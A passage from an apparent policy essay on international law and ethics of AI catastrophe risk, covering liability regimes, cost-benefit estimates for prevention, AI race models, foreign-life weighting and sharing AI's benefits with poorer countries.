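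If all five steps held, the conclusion would follow, but it would settle little about policy. States can choose how they protect life, as long as they have a working system of laws, licences and supervision. That requirement would rule out having no regulation, but American officials couldn't use it to decide whether a biology model needed another six months of tests. The argument goes beyond current law, chiefly at the second and fifth steps. It is still quite a respectable case for lawyers to put to a court, and climate lawyers have won with arguments that once looked no stronger.

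### Who pays afterwards

Under the climate opinion, a state can complain before any harm occurs. But victims of a disaster need money, and proving that a foreign government was negligent is slow and difficult. States have therefore agreed in advance who will pay for the harm caused by some dangerous technologies.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks at nuclear power as a possible model for AI. In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build reactors because an accident might ruin them, and insurers were reluctant to cover the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy private insurance of up to about $65 million and committed the federal government to helping cover larger claims. The $560 million cap that Goodin discussed comes from this scheme. The Paris Convention of 1960 set up a similar arrangement between European countries. It now has three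 layers of compensation: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state where the reactor is, and €300 million from the member states together.

Victims of a reactor accident don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. They can claim only against the reactor's operator, normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened. Lawyers call making only the operator liable "channelling". It means a farmer doesn't have to find out whether the operator, the builder or the firm that made a valve was at fault. It also means that a negligent valve-maker may pay nothing, which is why Germany and Austria objected when states were drafting the convention.

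Tran sees several difficulties in copying the nuclear liability system for AI. A reactor has one operator, usually a large one, but an AI product can involve several companies. Suppose a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model, and the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice. If the local company has to pay, it may go bankrupt and leave the patients with nothing. If the American developer has to pay, it becomes liable for a product it never saw. States would also have to agree on what counts as an AI accident, and poorer ones might not be able to afford their share of the fund. And if governments back the insurance, taxpayers would cover losses caused by products that companies profit from.

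The sums are also small compared with the most feared harms. The three layers of compensation under the Paris Convention total €1.5 billion. If a pandemic killed a million people, that would be €1,500 per death, and after extinction nobody would be left to claim compensation. A liability scheme may still make disasters less likely, because insurers charge careless companies more. But it works best for harms that are serious but limited, and it can't replace prevention. A scheme's reach also depends on which countries join. The Paris system had no link to the parallel system under the 1963 Vienna Convention until the late 1980s, and Tran notes that China belongs to neither.

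Space law is simpler and in some ways more generous to people abroad. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space is liable for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault, and there is no cap on the amount. This applies to private rockets too, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires states to supervise them. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

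The United States and China have both joined these space treaties, and so have accepted that a government can be liable for a private company's accident abroad, even if the government did nothing wrong. They did so when launches were rare and mostly governmental, and a fallen satellite is easy to trace to the country that launched it. Neither has ever been true of AI, but the treaties show that such liability is compatible with sovereignty, so a government that rejects it for AI needs a different reason.

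Where no special treaty applies, victims have much less to rely on. The International Law Commission's draft principles on sharing losses from cross-border accidents have the same scope as its articles on prevention, so they probably leave out the same AI harms. Even a state that wins a clear judgment may wait decades for compensation. The International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain for the *Corfu Channel* deaths in 1949, and the two governments didn't settle until the 1990s.

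### Owed to everyone, but with whose aim?

The term "erga omnes" describes to whom a state owes a duty. Whether that duty is agent-neutral is a separate question about what aim it sets, though both terms seem to involve the whole world.

The ban on torture is a standard example of an obligation erga omnes. Every state owes it to all the others, and any of them may complain about a breach. Yet it is agent-relative, because it forbids each state to torture anyone itself, even to stop another government from torturing more people. The no-harm rule is similar. In climate law, the United States and China each owe it to every other country, but each owes diligence only about activities within its own jurisdiction or control.

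A duty can also be agent-neutral without being erga omnes. Suppose Australia, Britain and Canada signed a treaty in which each promised the others that it would do all it could to reduce deaths from AI, whoever caused them. They would owe this duty only to one another, so Bolivia could not complain if Canada broke its promise.

In the earlier example of a race between states A and B, if the no-harm rule covered AI and states owed it to everyone, any country could object if A didn't control its own developers. Because the rule is agent-relative, A couldn't easily answer that B's project would have been worse. A's only legal reason to make B's AI safer would probably come from a general duty to cooperate.

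An obligation erga omnes helps with the problem that no one in particular seems to owe a duty to reduce AI deaths, or to be owed one. Under such an obligation, a state that fails to control its own companies breaches a duty it owes to every other state. But the duty is owed only to states, so a Bolivian patient would depend on some government to complain for her, and that government may choose not to. Even if it does complain, it may not get a hearing. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

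International law contains at least one duty that is nearly agent-neutral. The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide as well as not commit it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not itself committed the genocide at Srebrenica, in neighbouring Bosnia, but had broken the convention by failing to use its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces who did. The court held that each state must use all means reasonably available to it, and that states with more influence have a heavier duty. States with very different abilities to act therefore share the aim that no one commits genocide. They agreed to that aim by treaty after the Holocaust, but have made no similar agreement on AI.

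## What national interest recommends, and what changes when foreign lives count

Without a treaty on AI catastrophes, most governments will for now judge AI safety by how it benefits their own people. This standard is more demanding than it sounds, because a catastrophe that killed most of humanity would kill most Americans too. US agencies already have a method for deciding how much to spend to save American lives.

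### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use that method, cost-benefit analysis, to ask what the United States should spend on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. A ten-year programme of precautions costs $400 billion.
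2. It cuts the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand.
3. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
4. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
5. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
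6. The benefit comes ten years later than the cost. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year means dividing by 1.07¹⁰, or about 1.97, which leaves $646 billion.

The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure in 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range. The 7 per cent discount rate was also the highest that agencies had to use. Even so, the benefits exceed the costs by about 60 per cent. About four-fifths of the benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive in 2025.

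The 0.1 points in the second step is a judgement, since nobody has measured what such a programme would achieve. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. If we use their estimate, along with the department's main value for a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. On their cautious assumptions, the programme must cut the risk by at least about 0.06 points to pay for itself.

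Very little of the money is for AI. Shulman and Thornley's items add up to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Roughly $300 billion is for pandemics, including a national system to look for new pathogens in wastewater. They can defend that part without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

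AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. By the same cautious arithmetic, that sum would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000, which seems a modest goal for a decade of research. But the calculation leaves out delay, which may well be the biggest cost of a careful AI policy. The same figures do suggest that a government serving only Americans should give up no more than $646 billion for each tenth of a percentage point cut from the risk of catastrophe.

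### Old estimates and Ord's reply

The risk estimates that Shulman and Thornley use are getting old. Most come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Together these make about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley also cite a 2021 report in which Joseph Carlsmith put the AI risk above 10 per cent by 2070, and a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent. One of their pandemic surveys dates from 2008. Some of their other forecasts are newer, but all three AI estimates predate the agents that companies were testing in 2026.

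The assumption of constant risk may now be the weakest. Ord's 10 per cent came from a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrived. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the worst of the danger might be more than a decade off, which would make this decade safer than average. It could also come sooner. If half of Ord's AI risk fell within the next ten years, AI alone would carry a 5 per cent risk, well over twice their 1.85 per cent for all three dangers. Changing the 1.85 per cent wouldn't directly change the $646 billion, which is calculated without it. The 1.85 per cent only makes a cut of 0.1 percentage points look achievable, since that would remove about a twentieth of the danger.

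Shulman and Thornley posted a version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, and Ord replied there. He liked the project and agreed that concern for people alive today could justify a lot of spending, though perhaps not as much as they claimed. One of his objections was that they had shown only that the programme as a whole passed a cost-benefit test. Each part has to pass too, and if the average dollar barely pays for itself, many of the less effective dollars won't. He also pointed out that analysts usually distrust large spending decisions that depend on such speculative numbers.

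Ord also objected that if everyone dies, cost-benefit analysis counts the deaths but gives no further weight to the end of humanity. Many people think that would be a separate loss, because of the generations who might have lived or because of the thousands of past generations who handed something down to us. Shulman and Thornley had warned that an argument from future generations "overshoots", since it could justify ruinous sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. Ord answered that it needn't, because someone can care about future people and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of those alive now. His long-term target for spending on such risks was 1 per cent of world output.

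Thornley answered that a finance ministry can't use these broader arguments to estimate how much risk reduction to expect for each billion dollars. This is a fair point about budgeting. It shows that governments lack an agreed way to price the omitted losses, but not that those losses are small.

Ord also considered Britain, which has about a fifth as many people as the United States and whose government, he thought, valued each life at about a fifth as much. The same programme would therefore be worth roughly a twenty-fifth as much to Britain and would fail the British cost-benefit test badly. Under a test that counts only citizens, a large rich country has a strong reason to protect the world, while small or poor countries have hardly any, even when each person faces the same danger.

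### Counting the other 96 per cent

Shulman and Thornley say that saving people in other countries is a further reason to fund the programme, but they leave those people out of their cost-benefit calculation. Reducing the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, of which 181,500, or under 4 per cent, are American. Counting everyone lowers the programme's cost per life saved from about $2.2 million to $80,000.

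The $400 billion programme is worthwhile whether or not foreign lives count, but counting them can change the verdict on more expensive policies. Shulman and Thornley imagine an intervention that costs $1 trillion and achieves the same cut of 0.1 points. On the cautious figures, Americans would get only $646 billion of benefit, so the United States should reject it. A coalition that shared the cost could still find it worthwhile.

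The European Union would be a plausible partner. It has about 450 million people, and if it valued each life at half the American figure, the cut would be worth about $440 billion to it. The cut would be worth nearly $1.1 trillion to the two together. The United States could pay $590 billion and Europe $410 billion, and each would gain more than it paid. The table applies the same figures to three prices.

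| Cost of a 0.1-point cut | Worth it for the United States alone? | Worth it for the United States and the EU together? | Weight on a foreign life at which the United States should pay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| $1 trillion | No | Yes | About 2 per cent of an American life |
| $5 trillion | No | No | About 25 per cent |

The last column shows that even a little concern for foreigners can change the answer. A government could count one American as worth 40 foreigners and still find the $1 trillion programme worthwhile. That is far more partial than the 12-to-1 weight in the earlier choice between two safety programmes. If everyone counted equally, the cut would be worth almost $18 trillion. That doesn't mean the United States should pay that much by itself, since others would also gain and could pay a share. Kennan's objection that the money isn't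 the government's to give away would also get stronger as the bill rose.

These sums value every life at $7 million, and economists might well object. The value of a statistical life depends on what people will pay for safety, and Bolivians will pay less than Americans because they have less money. If each foreign life counted for a tenth as much, the worldwide benefit would fall to about $2.4 trillion, which would still justify the $1 trillion programme but not the $5 trillion one.

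The lower figure makes sense when the Bolivian government is spending Bolivian taxes, because people there might reasonably prefer a clinic to an expensive crash barrier. It makes much less sense when Americans are paying, because the amount a Bolivian could afford to pay to protect her life is no guide to how much her survival matters.

### How national interest can defeat itself

Each member joins the coalition because its own citizens gain, so the coalition doesn't depend on altruism. But each member would gain even more if the others contributed and it didn't. This is a problem for a defender of the national interest who might say that governments need only look after their own people intelligently.

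Parfit thought this was a problem for agent-relative moralities in general. He called such a theory directly collectively self-defeating if each person's own aims are achieved less well when everyone successfully follows it than when no one does. In one of his examples, you and a stranger each have four children who are about to die, and you can't communicate. Each of you can save either one of your own children or three of the other's. Two children survive if you each save your own, but six survive, three from each family, if you each save the other's.

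Parfit extended the point to lawyers. If two prisoners' lawyers each do the best they can for their own client, both clients can end up with longer sentences. This complicates Kennan's comparison of a government to a lawyer. Parfit also said that most governments believe they should give priority to their own citizens, but that in some cases all their citizens would be better off if no government did so.

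The following invented race between two equally careful states shows how. Transformative AI would bring their citizens benefits worth 100 in total, or nothing if there is a catastrophe. If both states race, or both hold back, they split the benefits equally. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if neither races, 10 per cent if one does and 20 per cent if both do. Each cell gives the expected benefit to a state's own citizens.

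| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 49 | 9 |
| **This state races** | 81 | 40 |

A government that cares only about its own citizens should race whatever the other government does. Racing gets it 81 instead of 49 if the other holds back, and 40 instead of 9 if the other also races. But if both governments reason like this, each gets 40 when both could have had 49, so both do worse even when each counts only its own citizens.

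A government that counted both populations equally would compare the totals, which are 98 if neither state races, 90 if one does and 80 if both do. It should hold back whatever the other state does. People in every other country have even more reason to want restraint, since they get no share of the benefits in the table, and a race raises their risk from 2 to 20 per cent.

Whether self-interest favours restraint depends on the size of the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the thresholds for a game in which two players are each either always safe or always unsafe. Against a safe rival, a player earns 59 by being safe, or 121.6 by being unsafe if no disaster follows. Against an unsafe rival, the figures are 5.4 and 68. So if the risk of disaster from unsafe development is below about 51.5 per cent, both players will be unsafe.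 Above 92.1 per cent, both will be safe. In between, each does best by copying the other, so both being safe and both being unsafe are stable outcomes. These percentages apply only to this game and aren't estimates about AI, but it is sobering that a player who stood to lose everything would still accept a 50 per cent risk.

### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build AI. Each team has some ability at building AI and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

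Each team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With *e* at 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. With *e* at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how able any team is, each will choose

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Here *μ* measures how widely ability varies between teams, and so how much it matters compared with corner-cutting. The formula balances two effects. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, which is worth more to a team that hates losing. It also makes a disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in *n*.

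If *μ* is 1 and two teams regard each other's success as a disaster, each chooses a safety level *s* of 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, both choose complete safety and the chance of catastrophe falls to zero.

Counting foreign lives could reduce a government's enmity toward its rivals. A government that cares about people everywhere has less reason to dread a rival's success, because a Chinese system that cured cancer would save Chinese patients and probably Americans too. Concern for people abroad can therefore make Americans safer, but only if the rival would use its AI tolerably well. Someone who cared equally about everyone could still dread the victory of a government that meant to dominate them.

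Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams' knowledge of each other's abilities could make the race more dangerous. With two bitter rivals and *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 67 per cent if each knows the other's ability. This may not be a good argument against letting states inspect each other's laboratories, because each team in the model chooses its safety level only once and can't respond to what the others do.

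*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models rivals that respond to each other, and it reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. In the model, two firms choose continuously how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. If the risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high, steady racing is no longer an equilibrium, and in between they may either race or keep pace with safety. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Continuous choice seems closer to the position of two governments, which can change course from month to month, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

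The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took any account of the losses to society. The same should be true of a government that gave some weight to deaths abroad. A model of three companies gives a rough idea of how much this would help.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives two reasons why each company goes too fast. The company counts only its own share of the losses from the danger it adds, and it wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Gan assumes that a race at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure from an AI Futures Project scenario, and calculates what happens when one or both reasons are removed.

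| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds, but they still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize, but each counts only its share of the danger | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The second row is closest to a world in which governments count foreign lives but remain rivals. The danger there falls by more than half but is still appalling. Removing the contest reduces it further, and a common rule reduces it most. Gan calls the numbers illustrative. If full speed carries only a 25 per cent risk, the contest explains about 44 per cent of the gap in danger between racing and a common rule, instead of 65 per cent. The model also describes companies protecting their investments, whereas governments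 have other fears. Still, it suggests that better motives won't be enough without an agreement.

The US government doesn't yet have such an agreement even with its own companies. In September 2026, six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race.

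### If the rival won't stop

The usual reply is that China might keep going. In the two-state race, a government that holds back alone gets 9 for its citizens when it could have had 40, and few voters would approve. Parfit's revision of self-defeating moralities takes account of this. He proposed that we should stop favouring our own people only if we believe that enough others will do the same. "Enough" means enough to leave even our own people better off than if everyone had favoured their own, which in a race between two states requires both to hold back.

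So Parfit's proposal supports a mutual limit but doesn't require either state to stop alone. An agent-neutral aim is stricter. In the example, a government that cared equally about everyone would stop alone, because doing so still lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10. That conclusion depends on the two states being equally careful. In the earlier case of states A and B, a reckless rival took the lead and the total risk went up.

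Gan finds that if one company alone slows to the agreed pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than a common rule would bring. A pledge by every company wouldn't last without enforcement, since each could gain by speeding up again. Both problems are reasons to make promises conditional and to check that they are kept. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

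Others reply that losing the race could be worse than the risk of running it. If the winner could dictate terms to everyone else, the loser's citizens might get much less than the 10 in the example. Suppose they would be so badly oppressed that losing scores −30. A state that holds back alone then has an expected score of −27, given the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing alone still brings 81, racing together 40 each, and holding back together 49.

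The fear of losing therefore gives each state a stronger reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't make a race better than an agreed limit that both sides could check. The worse a state thinks losing would be, the more it would lose by being cheated, so it would want much better verification before it signed. An official who thinks Chinese dominance would be intolerable has good reason to demand inspections.

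### How American agencies counted climate damage abroad

US federal agencies have already faced a version of this choice over climate change, because a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in Ohio does most of its damage in other countries. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, told agencies to focus on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents and to report any effects abroad separately. In 2010 the Obama administration nevertheless adopted a social cost of carbon that counted the harm one more ton would do worldwide, about $21. Its experts estimated that only 7 to 23 per cent of that harm would occur in the United States.

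The first Trump administration then counted only domestic damage, which lowered the figure to between about $1 and $7 a ton. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage in 2021, with an interim figure of $51, and the Environmental Protection Agency raised its own estimate to $190 in 2023. Shulman and Thornley note that counting people abroad can change decisions about power stations, fuel efficiency and climate agreements. For example, a rule that cuts emissions for $30 a ton is worth its cost if a ton does $51 of harm, but not if it does $7.

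In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised its general guidance to let agencies count some effects abroad, for instance where this would support international cooperation. The reasoning was close to Parfit's. Chinese emissions harm American farmers, so the United States gains if every government counts foreign damage, and it can hardly ask others to do this if it refuses to do so itself.

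The revision lasted a little over a year. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that produced the carbon estimates, withdrew its figures and ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 guidance. That May the office told agencies to stop putting a price on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law required it.

Under the restored guidance, an agency that proposed safety tests for AI models would justify them by the American lives they would save. It could report deaths prevented in Bolivia separately, but not in the main total. Some proposals for foreign-impact statements would give such effects more prominence. Agencies make these calculations only when they propose a regulation, so if the government leaves AI companies alone, nobody has to estimate the harm to anyone, at home or abroad.

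The climate figures also drew on decades of research into crops, heat and sea levels. Nobody has comparable research for AI, so an official who wanted to count foreign lives would have to start with estimates as rough as Ord's.

### What citizens will accept

Cost-benefit analysis can include foreigners indirectly, if citizens care about them. Shulman and Thornley argue that it should count what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, as it sometimes has. The US Department of Justice once justified making buildings more accessible partly by what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for others to have access. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for some cause, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it.

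A standard objection is that people who care about others also care about what those others have to pay, so the two cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't be paying. Bolivians won't be either if the United States funds the programme. To cover the $354 billion by which the $1 trillion programme fails the national test, each American would have to be willing to pay about $107 a year for ten years on behalf of everyone else.

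It is far from clear that they would. In a 2015 survey experiment, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. Some respondents read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. About 60 per cent approved in both groups, even though the higher toll meant killing 100 Iranian civilians for each American soldier saved.

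The question was about an enemy in wartime, and people may well feel differently about Bolivian patients or Australian allies. Answers to such questions also depend heavily on wording. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people thought human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 per cent when the question prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. Still, the Iranian result is a reason to doubt that voters will insist on counting foreign lives.

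Americans seem more cautious about AI than talk of a race suggests. When Gallup polled them in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

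Respondents were probably thinking of their own safety and data, and the question didn't say that China might get ahead. So the poll is poor evidence that they would accept a slower pace for the sake of people abroad. Self-interest may be reason enough for them to accept one when a danger threatens Americans too, but the poll doesn't show that they would do so to prevent harms that fall only on foreigners.

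## Sharing the benefits of AI with people abroad

Suppose nothing goes badly wrong, and American AI models design new drugs, American incomes double, and Bolivians end up slightly better off because a few of the drugs reach them. Bolivians might still think the United States owed them more, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) would agree. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, they argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, even people who didn't directly help develop it.

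People abroad might have a claim to share in the benefits of AI because of the risk they have borne, the work and tax revenue they have lost, their need, or a right to part of something that belonged to everyone. These grounds support different amounts for different people, and nationalists and statists can accept some of them more easily than others.

### Four grounds for a share

People who bear the risk of a venture normally get part of the return. If American AI gave everyone abroad a one in 100,000 chance of death, compensating them at the value of $7 million per life used earlier would cost $70 a person, or about $550 billion for 7.9 billion people. That is more than twice what the United States would spend on foreign aid if it met the UN target of 0.7 per cent of national income. Nationalists and statists can accept this reason for sharing, because it depends on what the United States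 has done to people abroad and doesn't require equality between them and Americans. But payment doesn't replace consent, and a country whose AI endangered nobody would owe nothing for this reason.

Compensation for lost work is harder to defend, because a client who automates an offshore call centre hasn't normally wronged its workers. The same would be true if companies later used robots to bring factory work home, as Abungu and colleagues think they may. But from 1962 to 2022 a federal programme helped American workers who lost their jobs to imports, though nobody had wronged them either. A statist could say that fellow citizens owe one another this sort of insurance because they live under the same trade laws, and that they don't owe it to people abroad.

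Lost tax revenue gives poorer countries a better argument. If a Bolivian firm replaces its bookkeepers with an American model, Bolivia loses the bookkeepers' income tax and the United States taxes the developer's profit. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) notes that countries with the chips and companies can decide how to tax them, while the others have to rent computing power. It favours taxes on the use of AI, which could raise money for both groups of countries. A nationalist could support this, since Bolivia would be taxing activity within its own borders. The United States' main duty would be to leave such taxes alone, but it might not. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

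The most widely supported reason for sharing the benefits of AI with people abroad is need. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people have a claim to a technology when it is the only way, or the best feasible way, to secure their basic rights. Miller, Nagel and Rawls could all accept something like this, and Rawls's duty of assistance is one version of it. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI isn't yet necessary to meet most basic needs, and that a claim based on rights ends once people's rights are secure.

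They add an argument from beneficence that has no such ceiling: if we can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, we ought to do it. Advanced AI is expensive to build, but they reply that the expense is small relative to the possible gains. That makes the principle much more demanding than it sounds, because almost any sacrifice is small relative to the gains if enough people benefit. The argument works better for sharing a model that already exists. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, then kept them secret for more than a century. We can see that this was wrong without a theory of common ownership. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

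Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that AI grew out of a common stock of knowledge. Its developers rely on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded science and text written by people all over the world. Robert Nozick denied that merely receiving a benefit obliges anyone to pay for it, but AI companies actively collect this material on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. So it seems fair to ask them for something in return, and a nationalist or statist who believes in fair play can agree.

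It is less clear that this gives everyone a share, since a fisherman on a remote island may have contributed nothing to a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace all the contributions, so the best practical course is to share the benefits with everyone. But if shares depend on contribution, rich countries have a strong claim to most of the money, since they paid for much of the science. To justify an equal share for the fisherman, one has to hold that knowledge or natural resources belong to humanity in common, or that it is unfair for anyone to do worse because of where he was born. Those are cosmopolitan premises, and Miller and Nagel would reject the second as a basis for equal shares.

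The reason for sharing also affects who gets the money. If the United States gave away $100 billion a year as a common inheritance, each of the world's 8.2 billion people would get about $12. If it gave the money only to the poorest tenth, they would get about $120 each, more than a tenth of the yearly income of someone living on $3 a day.

### The test of COVID-19 vaccines

Governments faced a similar choice in 2020 and 2021, when a few countries had vaccines that everybody needed. Anthony So and Joshua Woo reported in the *BMJ* that buyers had reserved 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020, before any regulator in the West had approved one. Just over half were for high-income countries, which had 14 per cent of the world's people. Canada had reserved enough to vaccinate its population several times over.

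COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth dose in January 2022 and had shipped nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023. The United States promised to donate more than a billion doses and delivered nearly 700 million. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while rich countries were giving boosters. A study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that vaccinating 40 per cent of people in every country by then would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths.

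The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and a group of philosophers, including Allen Buchanan, defended a limited priority for residents in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021). They proposed that a government could keep the doses it needed to bring deaths down to the level of a bad flu season, as long as it took reasonable public health measures. Societies tolerate that level of risk without declaring an emergency. The government would then have to share further doses, even if its scientists had invented the vaccine and its taxpayers had paid for it.

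The argument for giving everyone equal priority is that a dose should go where it does the most good. In the spring of 2021, a healthy 30-year-old in Ohio could get vaccinated while many nurses in poorer countries could not. Emanuel's group would allow this as long as American deaths stayed above the flu level. Someone who counted everyone equally would send the dose to one of those nurses, who was in more danger and could protect her patients by staying well. That seems right if we compare only the two people. But Emanuel's limited rule gives more weight to a government's special responsibility for its residents, and an elected government might conceivably follow it.

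Even under the limited rule, some of what governments did was wrong, though not always in the most notorious cases. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia. That is easy to defend, even though it looked selfish, because around 300 Italians were dying of COVID-19 each day and Australia had almost no cases. India's halt to most vaccine exports that spring, during a terrible wave of infections, is also easy to defend, although it badly damaged COVAX. It is much harder to defend the United States for holding tens of millions of AstraZeneca doses that its own regulator never authorised.

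As with the vaccines, a few countries host the developers of AI and can stop what they make from leaving. Vaccine deliveries also fell short of pledges, which is a reason to be wary of relying on promises of future AI profits. But the flu standard doesn't carry over well, because vaccination has a natural stopping point, and Americans will probably never decide that they have enough AI. The nearest equivalent might be to let a government put its residents first during an emergency, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks, and expect it to share afterwards.

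Sharing AI should usually deprive people at home of less than sharing vaccines does, which strengthens the case for sharing it. A dose of vaccine protects one person, but a Bolivian and an American can use the same model if there is enough computing power for both. However, rich countries made themselves safer by vaccinating people abroad, whereas they might endanger everyone by giving away a model that is good at designing pathogens.

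### Access, computing power or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides benefit-sharing proposals into three kinds: sharing access to AI systems, sharing the resources needed to build them, and sharing the money they make.

Access to AI would help people soonest. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft already do in some markets. Governments could pay part of the price, or developers could publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run it. A clinic in La Paz might then have a good diagnostic assistant within weeks. But the clinic would need an internet connection, and about a third of the world's people lacked a reliable one.

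Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the market may do much of this without help, since prices are falling and people in over 150 countries have downloaded free models. The longer-term problem is dependence, because if the clinic reaches the model through an API, a connection to software on the developer's computers, the developer can cut it off overnight. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) finds that subsidised API access lets more researchers take part but makes them more dependent on the companies. It recommends open weights and regional computing centres instead.

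Shared computing power would let people in poorer countries build or adapt AI systems, for example to work in Quechua or to advise farmers in the Andes. States could pool money to buy it, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests public computing facilities with an explicit mandate to serve developing countries, with development banks and donors sharing the cost. The benefits would take years to arrive, because computers are of little use without engineers. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

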